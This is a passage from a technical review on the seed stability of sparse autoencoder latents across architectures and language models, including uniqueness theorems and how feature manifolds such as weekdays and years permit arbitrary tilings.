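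### ReLU ahead on GPT-2

Paulo and Belrose compared TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with two kinds of SAE that have an L1 penalty, the ordinary ReLU SAE and the Gated SAE, which uses one calculation to decide whether a latent is active and another to set its strength. Both L1 kinds shared more latents across seeds than TopK did. For ReLU, the difference remained at equal sparsity.

Gerasimov and colleagues give figures for five architectures at layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. One of them, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to reconstruct each input at several sparsity levels, starting with only the most active latent and adding more up to k. As before, a latent is stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

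| Architecture | Latents active at once | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
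| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With just over 60 latents active, almost none of ReLU's latents are unstable, compared with 9.8% of TopK's, but ReLU explains six percentage points less of the variance. Gerasimov and colleagues see this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction.

That is only a partial answer, because the result depends on which quantity a comparison holds equal. Bussmann and colleagues criticise an earlier evaluation of JumpReLU for comparing SAEs with quite different sparsity. Here sparsity is about equal, but one can also compare SAEs that reconstruct equally well. ReLU with 91 active latents and TopK with 32 explain nearly the same variance, yet 0.6% of the ReLU latents are unstable, compared with 5.3% of the TopK latents. JumpReLU with 93 active latents and TopK with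 80 both explain 90.2% of the variance, and JumpReLU has a third as many unstable latents. So the architecture has an effect of its own, though ReLU needs almost three times as many active latents as TopK to reconstruct equally well.

TopK and BatchTopK latents are almost equally stable, so it hardly matters whether the limit on active latents applies to each token or to a whole batch. Raising k makes TopK latents less stable, but tripling the number of active latents in JumpReLU SAEs only slightly reduced the share of stable latents.

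### TopK ahead on Pythia and Gemma 2

Song and colleagues trained seven architectures on the residual streams of Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. The Pythia SAEs had 16,384 latents and three seeds, the Gemma SAEs 65,536 latents and two seeds, and each saw 500 million tokens. The researchers tried several sparsity settings for each architecture and picked the one with the highest PW-MCC, the average cosine between matched latents:

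| Architecture | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

P-Anneal starts with an L1 penalty and gradually changes it into one that is closer to counting the active latents.

JumpReLU ranks near the bottom for repeatability on Pythia but second on Gemma, so an architecture's rank can differ between models. BatchTopK trails TopK on Pythia but not on GPT-2, possibly because it was still improving on Pythia when training stopped.

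Choosing the best setting for each architecture means the SAEs differ in both sparsity and reconstruction. On Pythia, the best TopK SAE had k = 20, the lowest value tried, and the best ReLU SAE had the strongest penalty tried. Even sparser SAEs might have agreed more, which would fit the results on GPT-2. On Gemma, however, k = 80 was the best value tried, ahead of 20 and 40, so a lower k is not always better.

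### Can the scores explain the conflict?

Gerasimov and colleagues count the latents whose cosine with their counterpart is above a threshold, while Song and colleagues average the cosines. The two measures could in principle rank the same dictionaries in opposite orders. Suppose 80% of the latents in dictionary A have a cosine of 0.75 with their counterparts and the rest have 0.10, while 65% of those in dictionary B have 0.98 and the rest have 0.50. A has more latents above 0.7, but its average cosine is 0.62 and B's is 0.81.

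If this were the explanation, B would take the lead at a stricter threshold such as 0.9. But when Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold, ReLU stayed ahead of TopK at every threshold they tried.

In the ReLU SAEs with 62 active latents, 81% of latents have a counterpart with a cosine of 0.7 or more in at least 95% of the other SAEs. So on average, at least 77% of latents have such a counterpart in any one other SAE. Even if the remaining latents all had a cosine of zero, the average cosine would be at least 0.54, well above the 0.47 on Pythia. One-to-one matching could lower this a little, but it rarely changes much for SAEs of equal size. The two groups' ReLU SAEs must therefore really differ in how repeatable they are.

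There is no such conflict for TopK. About 83% of the matched pairs on Pythia had a cosine similarity above 0.58, and on GPT-2 the average latent had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in about 75% of the other SAEs.

Nelson and colleagues suggest that decoder directions can be fairly stable even when activations are not, and contrast the results of Song and colleagues with those of Paulo and Belrose. This may help explain why Paulo and Belrose, who require encoders as well as decoders to match, found so little overlap between TopK SAEs. It doesn't explain the ranking of architectures, because Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions and still find ReLU more stable.

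### Dead and rarely active latents

The number of dead latents may explain the difference better. On Pythia, Song and colleagues' ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had more dead or rarely active latents than their TopK and Gated SAEs. The histogram of cosine similarities for the ReLU latents peaks at zero, which lowers the average.

If the live ReLU latents agreed as well as the TopK latents, with an average cosine of 0.82, and the dead ones averaged 0.10, the overall average would be 0.68 with a fifth of the latents dead. Nearly half would have to be dead for it to fall to 0.47. Dead latents may therefore explain a good part of the gap between ReLU and TopK, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it.

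Rarely active latents also lower the score. Among the TopK latents on Pythia, those active on 0.1 to 2.4 of every million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their matches, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most active latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term to reduce dead latents. It trained any latent that had been inactive for more than 20 batches in a row to reconstruct what the active latents had missed. This could have made their ReLU SAEs more repeatable.

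The choice of network may matter too. Both comparisons that favour ReLU used GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma 2. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to train both groups' versions of the ReLU SAE on the same network and score the live latents separately.

### Artificial data with known directions

Song and colleagues tested TopK and ReLU autoencoders on artificial data with 16 known directions, three active at a time. TopK recovered the directions with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU. The researchers had expected TopK to do well because exact sparsity can make a dictionary unique under ideal conditions.

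However, the test suits TopK because the SAE had exactly as many latents as there were directions, and k was 3. Nobody knows the right value of either number for a language model.

The ReLU score is also hard to interpret because the vectors had only eight dimensions, where even random directions match quite well. By a rough calculation, pairing 16 random directions with 16 others gives an average cosine of about 0.6, ignoring signs, so the ReLU SAE had recovered almost nothing.

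One possible reason for the gap between the TopK and ReLU SAEs is that the strengths of the true directions came from a Gaussian distribution, so half of them were negative. A ReLU latent can't have a negative activation, so a ReLU SAE would need two latents for each direction. The TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proof keeps negative values. If the encoder in the experiment did too, part of the gap is due to signs and not to how each architecture enforces sparsity.

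TopK also loses much of its advantage when the dictionary is the wrong size. The earlier example with twice as many latents as directions used TopK, and agreement between seeds was only 0.77. With 80 latents for 800 directions, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. Song and colleagues think language models resemble the second case, with many more concepts than an SAE has latents.

A single dictionary can be too large for some concepts and too small for others. In another experiment, Song and colleagues divided the 800 directions into ten groups, some more common than others, and drew each input from one group. The number of latents a group received grew roughly as its frequency to the power of 1.4, so a group twice as common as another received about 2.6 times as many. Common groups can therefore end up with spare latents, while rare groups get too few to represent all their directions.

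Song and colleagues also varied k, using 40 latents for 40 directions with eight active at a time. Recovery was best at k = 8. It fell sharply at lower values, where latents had to merge directions or leave some out, and more slowly at higher values. They attribute the slower decline to near-duplicate latents, since different seeds can lead to different choices among them. When the true number of active directions is uncertain, they advise setting k slightly too high, at about 1.2 to 1.5 times that number.

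Near-duplicates could explain why a higher k makes TopK less stable on GPT-2. But this experiment is weak evidence for that explanation, because the vectors again had eight dimensions. Any eight linearly independent directions can reconstruct any such vector if activations can be negative, so a perfect reconstruction would not identify the true directions.

### How a penalty can reduce the choice

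Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a penalty or an extra constraint leaves fewer solutions that are almost equally good. To see how this might work for L1, suppose all activation vectors lie in a plane, at angles between 0 and 90 degrees, and two latents can be active at once. Decoder directions at 0 and 90 degrees can reconstruct every vector exactly. So can directions at −10 and 100 degrees, or any other pair less than 180 degrees apart that encloses the data. The TopK loss is zero for all these pairs, so the starting weights may determine which pair training reaches.

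An L1 penalty is lower for the pair at 0 and 90 degrees than for the pair at −10 and 100, whose activations add up to 23% more for every vector. The penalty therefore pulls the directions in towards the edges of the data, whatever the seed. It wouldn't help on an evenly covered circle, which has no edges, so the cut points there would remain arbitrary.

HierarchicalTopK may narrow the choice in a similar way. The most active latent must reconstruct each input as well as it can alone, and widening the pair in the example moves the nearest latent away from every vector. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) reports that this kind of training gives more latents with high activations and shifts the dictionary towards latents that are active less often. Both changes would be expected if a single latent accounts for more of each input's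 reconstruction.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that an L1-style penalty partly explains JumpReLU's results. The original JumpReLU design, like the version Song and colleagues used, instead penalises the number of active latents. That number is about the same for both pairs in the example, so this penalty would barely favour one over the other. Different penalties could be one reason JumpReLU did well on GPT-2 and badly on Pythia, though it did well on Gemma even without an L1-style penalty.

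The encoder also affects repeatability. When Choi and colleagues replaced the usual one-step encoder with a separate search for the best sparse activations on each input, agreement between seeds rose for both vision and language models. Some of the instability may therefore come from how SAEs calculate activations, not only from the penalty or k.

### Half-spaces and wedges

The architecture also affects the shape of the tiles. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies a latent's receptive field, the set of activation vectors on which the latent is active. A latent's tile is the part of a manifold inside this set.

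A ReLU latent i is active wherever eᵢ · x + cᵢ is above zero. This region, its receptive field, has a flat boundary, so it is a half-space (everything on one side of a line in two dimensions, or of a plane in three). A JumpReLU latent's receptive field is also a half-space, but its boundary lies where eᵢ · x + cᵢ equals the latent's threshold.

A TopK latent is active only where its sum is among the k largest, so the boundaries of its receptive field depend on the other latents. The field consists of wedges or, in higher dimensions, pyramids.

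Suppose the inputs lie on a circle of radius 1, and three latents have encoder weights of length 1 that point to 60, 180 and 300 degrees. If each latent has a bias of −0.5, a ReLU latent is active on inputs within 60 degrees of its encoder direction, and the three tiles meet at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. A TopK SAE with k = 1 and the same weights has the same tiles, because the latent with the nearest encoder direction always has the largest sum.

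Suppose that with another seed, the middle latent points to 190 degrees instead of 180. In the ReLU SAE, its tile moves to between 130 and 250 degrees, and the other two tiles stay where they were. No latent is then active between 120 and 130 degrees, and two are active between 240 and 250. In the TopK SAE, the cut points move to 125 and 245 degrees, halfway between neighbouring encoder directions. All three tiles change, but there is still no gap or overlap.

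Distance from the centre affects the ReLU tiles but not the TopK tiles. On a circle of radius 2, each ReLU tile would widen from 120 to 151 degrees.

In a real TopK SAE, a latent for Tuesday also competes with latents for everything else about the token, so whether it is active can depend on how many unrelated latents respond more strongly. Two seeds that divide the week in the same way could still give different tiles because they represent the rest of the text differently. This might contribute to TopK's lower stability on GPT-2, but no experiment has isolated the effect.

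The difference in shape may not matter much after training. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) notes that the fixed threshold BatchTopK SAEs use after training turns them into JumpReLU SAEs. Their latents are then active on half-spaces too. In a test in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder*, switching a trained TopK SAE to a fixed threshold lowered explained variance only from 85.8% to 85.1%. Such a switch leaves the decoder directions unchanged, so it can't affect how well they match across seeds.

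During training, the shapes can affect which concepts an SAE learns. Hindupur and colleagues argue that ReLU and JumpReLU suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest, and that TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and all need about the same number of latents.

*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tests which kinds of concepts different SAE architectures can capture. On artificial clusters in two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU latents could not isolate a cluster that no straight line separated from the others, and TopK did poorly too. In another test, TopK reconstructed concepts poorly when they had more dimensions than k. Because each architecture suits different concepts, two architectures can learn different latents from the same activations even if training works well for both.

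Hindupur and colleagues list the days of the week among the concepts that flat boundaries cannot separate. This is doubtful for a single day, because the days are arranged in a circle and a straight line can cut any arc off a circle. The difficulty arises when concepts lie at different distances in the same direction, or when one concept lies in the middle of the others.

### The week in Llama 3.1 8B

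Bhalla and colleagues looked for these shapes in SAEs trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model on 420 prompts that gave a time and a day of the week, and found the three main dimensions along which the activation vectors varied. They then sampled points throughout this space, passed them through each SAE and coloured each point by its most active latent.

In each architecture, different latents were most active around different days, but TopK divided the space more by angle and ReLU with L1 more by flat cuts, much as Hindupur and colleagues predict.

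The evidence is a set of pictures that colour each point by its strongest latent. This hides any overlap between latents, which is where ReLU and TopK should differ most. Many of the sampled points also lie away from the manifold, where the model's representation of a day may never fall. Bhalla and colleagues allow for this by sizing each point according to how well the SAE reconstructs it.

If the days are separate clusters, as Gupta and colleagues found in the same model, the difference in shape may have little effect on how the days are divided, because a flat cut and an angular cut through the gap between Monday and Tuesday leave the same days on each side. A true continuum has no gaps, so the two shapes could divide it into different tiles.

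### Matching latents between architectures

Most studies measure how consistent each architecture's latents are across seeds, rather than whether different architectures, such as TopK and ReLU SAEs, find the same latents. In their review of earlier work, Suvorikova and colleagues mention matching latents across dictionary sizes, seeds, layers and models. Direct matching between architectures is much rarer, and nobody seems to have published a simple figure such as the share of TopK latents that have a ReLU counterpart with similarity above 0.7.

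Bhalla and colleagues compared their Llama SAEs using optimal transport, which matches one set of latents to another so that the total difference between them is as small as possible. The decoder directions matched poorly, especially for SpaDE, a design by Hindupur and colleagues in which a latent's activation depends on the distance to a learned point instead of on a direction. Activations on random text matched slightly better, but there was still no clear match.

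When Bhalla and colleagues used only inputs from one manifold, such as the days of the week, the match was strong. They conclude that the SAEs share the geometry of the manifold but not the individual latents. We would expect this if each architecture divides the same curve in different places.

However, some of this agreement is inevitable. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, whatever its latents are. The weak match between decoder directions is also hard to attribute to architecture, because even SAEs of the same architecture can differ across seeds. Applying the same matching to two TopK SAEs trained with different seeds would provide a baseline.

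## When is a dictionary unique in theory, and how does a manifold break uniqueness?

When SAEs learn different latents from the same activations, either training has failed to find the best dictionary or several dictionaries are equally good. Research on sparse coding gives conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data. Feature manifolds violate these conditions, but the resulting dictionaries can still look alike.

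### The spark condition

Leave out the constant vector b and write D for the matrix whose columns are the m decoder directions, so that the reconstruction is Df. A list of activations f is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero. D satisfies the spark condition at sparsity k if, for all k-sparse f and f′,

Df = Df′ implies f = f′

In other words, no vector has two different k-sparse descriptions. Song and colleagues also give the condition as spark(D) > 2k, where spark(D) is the size of the smallest set of linearly dependent directions. The factor of two appears because two k-sparse descriptions of a vector can use up to 2k directions in total, and subtracting one description from the other gives a combination of those directions that sums to zero.

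Their uniqueness theorem comes from Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* Suppose that every data vector equals Df for some k-sparse f, that D satisfies the spark condition, and that the data cover the possible combinations of latents well enough. If a second dictionary D′ of the same size also reconstructs all the data exactly with k-sparse activations, then

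D′ = DPΛ

where P reorders the directions and Λ rescales them. The two dictionaries are then equivalent. In the original theorem, only one of them has to satisfy the spark condition.

The proof is short for k = 1. Each data vector is a multiple of one direction in D and of one direction in D′, so every direction in D is parallel to one in D′. Two directions in D can't be parallel to the same direction in D′, because they would then be parallel to each other, which the spark condition forbids. The directions therefore pair off one to one.

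For k = 2, each pair of latents in D spans a plane. Given enough data vectors in that plane, at least two that are not parallel must use the same pair of latents in D′, so that pair spans the same plane. The plane of latents 1 and 2 meets the plane of latents 1 and 3 only along direction 1, which identifies that direction. This step works only if latent 1 is active with different latents in different data vectors.

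### How far real SAEs are from the theorem

If k of m latents are active, there are C(m, k) possible combinations of active latents. Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 random vectors from each combination are enough to make the dictionary unique. If the same activations have to work for every dictionary that satisfies the spark condition, k × C(m, k)² vectors in total are enough.

The small artificial test by Song and colleagues, in which TopK did well, easily meets the first requirement. It had 16 directions with three active at a time, which gives 560 combinations and requires 2,240 vectors. They used 50,000. For the TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2, with 16,384 latents and k = 64, there are about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ combinations, and training used only a billion tokens. The theorem's data requirement is sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so a dictionary could be unique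 with far less data, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also assumes exact reconstruction, but the GPT-2 SAEs left about 11% of the variance unexplained.

Song and colleagues argue that training pushes TopK SAEs towards the spark condition. Their proof relies on a round-trip property, meaning that if you decode any k-sparse f into a vector and encode that vector, you get f back. An SAE with this property satisfies the spark condition because one vector can't have two encodings. They show that the property holds if the SAE reconstructs its training data perfectly and every k-sparse f is the encoding of some training vector.

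No finite dataset contains all of these. The usual one-step encoder could also return the right activations for every pair of latents only if each latent's encoder weights were perpendicular to every other latent's decoder direction, which is impossible with more latents than dimensions. An SAE with this encoder may still satisfy the spark condition, but the argument doesn't prove that it does.

### Approximate reconstruction and imperfect training

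Nelson and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that allows small reconstruction errors. It replaces the spark condition with a limit on how much the dictionary can stretch or shrink a list of activations z:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The limit has to hold only for the latents active on either of two inputs from the data, not for every combination of latents. If two SAEs meet this condition and their data are varied enough, their dictionaries and activations agree approximately, and the disagreement goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough on its own, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct equally well and still activate different latents.

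Peng and colleagues compare dictionaries of different sizes when M atomic directions describe every input exactly, with at most K active at once. Under similar conditions, no dictionary can describe all inputs with fewer than K active latents, and any dictionary with fewer than M latents must use at least 2K on some inputs. They also prove that an SAE that is too small can still recover an atom whose frequency is well above the combined frequency of all the atoms beyond the m most common. This result requires that any two atoms sometimes occur apart.

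Even if a unique best dictionary exists, training may not find it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 ReLU SAEs on sums of known directions, with 256 directions in 64 dimensions and four to eight active on average. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but none recovered the whole dictionary. For a typical true direction, the closest latent had a cosine similarity with it of only 0.47 to 0.73. In one setting, doubling the training time raised this figure from 0.727 to 0.729. The SAEs had between 75 and 123 latents active at once, more than the 64 dimensions, so they were far less sparse than the theorem assumes.

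Nelson and colleagues had more success with data built from sparse sums of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. Ordinary TopK dictionaries trained from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.61, while those from a modified SAE reached 0.999. The modified SAE allowed negative activations, which these data contained, penalised overlap between directions that are active together, and refined its activations in five steps. SAEs can therefore learn almost the same dictionary from different seeds when the data are sparse sums of distinct directions.

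In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the best solution for a simplified SAE and find that it fully recovers the true features only if they are so sparse that hardly any two occur together. In one of their examples, two features point in opposite directions with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. They nearly cancel, and the SAE assigns them strengths of 0.2 and 0.

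But extreme sparsity wouldn't make a manifold's latents unique. Even if an activation vector contains only a circle, the circle has no single direction for an SAE to recover.

### Why a circle breaks the conditions

Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. Suppose an SAE has a latent for each month, with the decoder directions evenly spaced around a circle. February lies halfway between January and March, so

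February = 0.58 × January + 0.58 × March

If two latents can be active at once, the SAE can represent February with its own latent or with the other two. The spark condition at k = 2 requires every set of four directions to be linearly independent, but these three are already dependent.

The same applies to manifolds with more dimensions. If a manifold spans s dimensions and s is less than 2k, the spark condition allows at most s latents to tile it.

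Real decoder directions rarely lie in exactly the same plane, so they may satisfy the spark condition even when they are nearly dependent. Suppose that the directions for January, February and March each have a component of length 0.1 outside the plane, perpendicular to those of the other two. The three directions are then independent, but replacing February with a combination of the other two changes the reconstruction by only a tenth as much as it changes the activations. An SAE with imperfect reconstruction could easily learn either description. This is why the newer theorems limit how close directions can come to being dependent.

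Using only two latents doesn't make the dictionary unique either, at least if activations can be negative. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane can reconstruct the whole circle. The spark condition may now hold, but the data don't cover enough combinations of latents. The two latents are nearly always active together, and there is no second plane to single out either direction. This also violates the requirement in Peng and colleagues' result that atoms sometimes occur apart.

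Bhalla and colleagues instead prove a theorem about recovering the subspace that a manifold spans. If the manifold spans s dimensions, some group of s latents spans the same subspace, and the absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary is below 1/(2s − 1), then an ideal sparse encoder with low error represents the manifold with that group. For a circle the limit is 1/3, so the directions must be more than 70 degrees apart. Ignoring signs, a plane fits only two such directions, which rules out tiling the circle with many latents. Even under these conditions, the theorem determines only the plane, not the two directions within it.

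### Rotating every cut point

Suppose activation vectors are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE divides the circle into n equal tiles. If we rotate every encoder and decoder direction by an angle φ, a point at angle θ + φ gets the same activations and error as the point at θ did before. Because the points are spread evenly, the average loss is unchanged. This holds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs, with or without a sparsity penalty.

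If each latent is active only on its own tile, at the best strength, the average squared error is

½ (1 − sin(2π/n) / (2π/n))

with angles in radians. The position of the cut points doesn't appear in the formula. Different seeds could therefore stop at any rotation, with no reason to prefer one.

Neighbouring directions within each dictionary are 360/n degrees apart, so if two dictionaries have random rotations, a direction in one is at most 180/n degrees from the nearest direction in the other. The lowest possible cosine between these nearest directions is cos(180°/n).

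| Tiles | Lowest cosine | Average cosine | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.827 | 0.293 |
| 4 | 0.707 | 0.900 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 0.924 | 0.974 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.006 |

With four or more tiles, every latent passes the usual cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, wherever the cut points are, and with 24 tiles every latent would pass even a threshold of 0.99. A study that compares only decoder directions would therefore report perfect agreement between dictionaries that divide the circle in different places.

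The difference would be visible in the activations. A tile in one dictionary overlaps its nearest counterpart in the other by 50% to 100% of its width, and by 75% on average, regardless of the number of tiles. On average, both latents are active on 62% of the points where at least one of them is active.

A removal test, which switches the latents off, would also reveal the shift. In Li's study of image models, a pair usually passed this test if its layer error was at most 0.25. With 24 tiles and an average shift of a quarter of a tile, the layer error is about 0.50, although the cosine is 0.998. Only shifts of less than an eighth of a tile would pass, and one random rotation in four produces a shift that small.

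### When arbitrary directions do produce orphans

A manifold can explain latents whose nearest counterpart in another SAE has a low cosine similarity only if the SAE has few latents for the number of dimensions the feature spans. When latents finely tile a circle, two SAEs may divide it at different points, but each latent still has a counterpart with a high cosine similarity.

In the extreme case, a feature gets a single latent that points in a random direction. A cosine threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 45.6 degrees, so in a plane the latents from two seeds match with probability 45.6/180, or 0.25. The probability is (1 − 0.7)/2 = 0.15 in three dimensions and about 0.02 in eight.

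A dictionary with three latents for the days of the week is an intermediate case. Suppose the days are evenly spaced and equally common, and the latents cover two, two and three days. This division can be placed in seven equally good ways. If each of two seeds lands on one of them at random, on average 13/21 of the latents (about 62%) have a counterpart with cosine similarity above 0.7. No latent has such a counterpart if the two placements differ by one day, but all three do if they differ by two.

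### What fixes the cut points

Few manifolds in a real network are likely to be as uniform as this circle. If the days are separate points and the SAE has seven latents, the best dictionary has one latent per day and no error. Rotating it by half a day would put every direction 25.7 degrees from the nearest day and raise the squared error to 0.19. The gaps between the days therefore fix the directions, wherever in a gap the cut point lies. With only three latents, as above, separate days leave seven choices of dictionary instead of a continuum.

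The ends of an open curve also fix the cut points, and the start of the line may do the same for the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For example, the best way to divide an evenly covered arc of 90 degrees into three tiles is to cut it at 30 and 60 degrees. But moving the first cut point from 30 to 35 degrees raises the error on the arc by only about 5%, and training may never correct this if the arc makes up a tiny part of the total loss.

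If data are spread unevenly along the curve, this mostly affects how wide the tiles are. With many narrow tiles, the squared error is lowest when tile width is proportional to the frequency of the data to the power of −1/3, so a stretch that is eight times as common should have tiles half as wide. If frequency changes gradually, all the cut points can still slide along the curve, with the tiles widening or narrowing, and the loss hardly changes. Sharp peaks and gaps in the data leave the cut points less freedom to slide.

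Variation in radius can instead limit how many latents help reduce the loss. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on points from spheres with different numbers of dimensions. When every point was at distance 1 from the centre, adding latents could keep lowering the loss, and on higher-dimensional spheres it could take at least 10,000 latents for the loss to level off. When distances varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. They think the SAEs had learned a basis, which needs one latent for each direction along each axis because activations can't be negative.

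The threshold in these architectures probably explains the change. A ReLU latent needs a negative bias to be active on only a narrow tile, which makes the tile's width depend on the radius. With encoder weights of length 1 and biases of −0.5, no latent would be active at a radius of 0.5. The width of a TopK tile doesn't depend on the radius, so TopK SAEs might continue to tile. Michaud and colleagues consider variation in radius the more realistic case and say it is probably the strongest argument against the worry that manifolds take up most of a large dictionary.

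Yet varying the radius doesn't make the dictionary unique. If the points still cover all angles evenly, the basis can rotate without changing the loss. In a plane, each direction in one such basis has a cosine of at least 0.707 with the nearest direction in another. In s dimensions the minimum is 1/√s, which is 0.5 in four dimensions. Latents can therefore become orphans even without tiles.

The number of latents active at once, k, also affects whether an SAE tiles a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues built 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on sums of a few manifolds at a time. With k near 4, a small group of latents could reconstruct each manifold. With a lower k, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and with a higher k, many redundant latents were active on each point. The choice of k may therefore determine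 whether there are any cut points to compare.

### What the cut-point explanation predicts

If arbitrary cut points cause much of the instability, several things should be true of trained SAEs:

- Cut points should vary between seeds. Suppose you order inputs by their position on a manifold, such as the year, and mark where one latent gives way to the next. Marks from many seeds should spread out along a true continuum, but collect in the same places if gaps or ends fix them. This is the most direct test.
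- On finely tiled manifolds, matched latents should agree much better in direction than in activation.
- Whole groups should match better than single latents. The latents for a manifold should span nearly the same subspace in every SAE, and replacing the whole group should change the reconstruction less than replacing one latent. Gerasimov and colleagues report that unstable latents do span recurring subspaces, but this would also be true if seeds grouped unrelated word fragments differently.
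- Latents that tile the same manifold should rarely be active together, except near cut points, unlike the parts of a combination such as a blue square.
- Orphans should mostly come from features with few latents for their number of dimensions. Paulo and Belrose found an orphan for common words in legal language whose best match had a cosine of 0.27. If the other SAE had a full basis for the same feature, with two latents per dimension, the feature would need at least 14 dimensions.
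- Longer training should not make the cut points agree, but more latents on the same manifold should raise the cosines between nearest neighbours.

The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues predicts instead that SAEs of different sizes, or trained on different data, share the most common atoms. They found that 26% to 59% of decoder directions had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7 in an SAE trained on different data, compared with at most 15% for principal components, the main directions of variation in the data. This is evidence of shared structure, but four or more tiles on a circle would also pass this test under any rotation. Peng and colleagues also matched latents whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.7. This test is stricter for tiles, but about three in five random rotations would still pass if the tiles were narrow.

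## Do trained dictionaries show the signs of arbitrary cuts?

In a short note on known problems with SAEs, Bhalla and colleagues claim that arbitrary cuts explain much of the instability. They argue that a manifold has many equivalent bases and tilings, so SAEs with different starting weights can learn different but equally valid latents. They think manifolds also explain why descriptions of single latents can mislead and why steering with a single latent often works badly, since a single direction leads off the manifold.

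They infer the point about seeds from geometry and don't test it. Their experiments examine how SAEs represent manifolds, using SAEs that differ in architecture, dictionary size and sparsity but never in seed alone.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, the same small group of latents is active at every point and spans the manifold's subspace. In shattering, each latent is active on its own patch, and the patches hardly overlap. In dilution, several latents cover each patch, and the set of active latents changes gradually along the manifold.

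Seeds can produce different latents in all three cases. When an SAE captures a manifold, the basis can rotate, and when it shatters one, the cut points can move. Under dilution, SAEs can also divide a single patch among its latents in different ways.

To tell the three apart, Bhalla and colleagues look at which latents are active together. They fit an Ising model, a statistical model borrowed from physics, which gives each pair of latents a and b a coupling J. The coupling is positive if the two are active together more often than the other latents' activity would suggest, and negative if they are active together less often. For a group G of latents, they compute

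ρ(G) = average of sign(J) over all pairs in G

A captured manifold has a small group with ρ near 1, and a shattered one has a large group with ρ near −1. Dilution gives values in between, because latents on the same patch have positive couplings and latents on different patches have negative ones.

Bhalla and colleagues found mostly dilution in Llama 3.1 8B. They used prompts about nine concepts, including age, temperature, colour and political bias, and selected the latents whose directions best explained each concept's activation vectors. The reconstruction kept improving well beyond two or three latents before it levelled off. If the SAEs had captured the manifolds, two or three latents would have been enough for a curve that spans two or three dimensions.

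### Years, temperatures and weekdays

The SAEs therefore spread manifolds over many latents, but this doesn't show whether they cut the manifolds in arbitrary places. The years are the most informative example on that question. The activation vectors for 199 years formed a helix. In most of the SAEs, some latents responded to the last digit of the year, becoming active every ten years, and others responded to the decade.

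If each turn of the helix is a decade, a last-digit latent covers the same strip of every turn. In most of the SAEs, despite their different architectures, the edges of that strip lie between one digit and the next. These latents therefore tile the years with cuts that follow the way people write numbers.

Temperature is a more promising candidate for arbitrary cuts. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a blog post about the same work by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind it, describes latents for cold weather and extreme heat at opposite ends of the temperature curve. Nothing obvious determines where cold should end, so the cut points in the middle could easily vary between SAEs, but the post doesn't compare them.

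The weekdays are weaker evidence, because Gupta and colleagues found that Llama represents them as seven separate states. Bhalla and colleagues found that the model's answers changed smoothly when they moved its activation vector from one day to the next. But a network's output is a continuous function of its activations, so some gradual change would occur even between separate states. The result shows that the model can process activation vectors between those for Wednesday and Thursday, but ordinary text may never produce them.

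### A shared space of about 500 dimensions

If unstable latents are different divisions of the same structure, they should span the same subspace in every SAE, even though no individual latent recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this across random seeds with the 96 TopK SAEs they had trained on GPT-2.

They first estimated how many dimensions each group of latents spans. For a matrix of decoder directions with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how far the directions spread along each axis, the effective rank is

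ER = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσ

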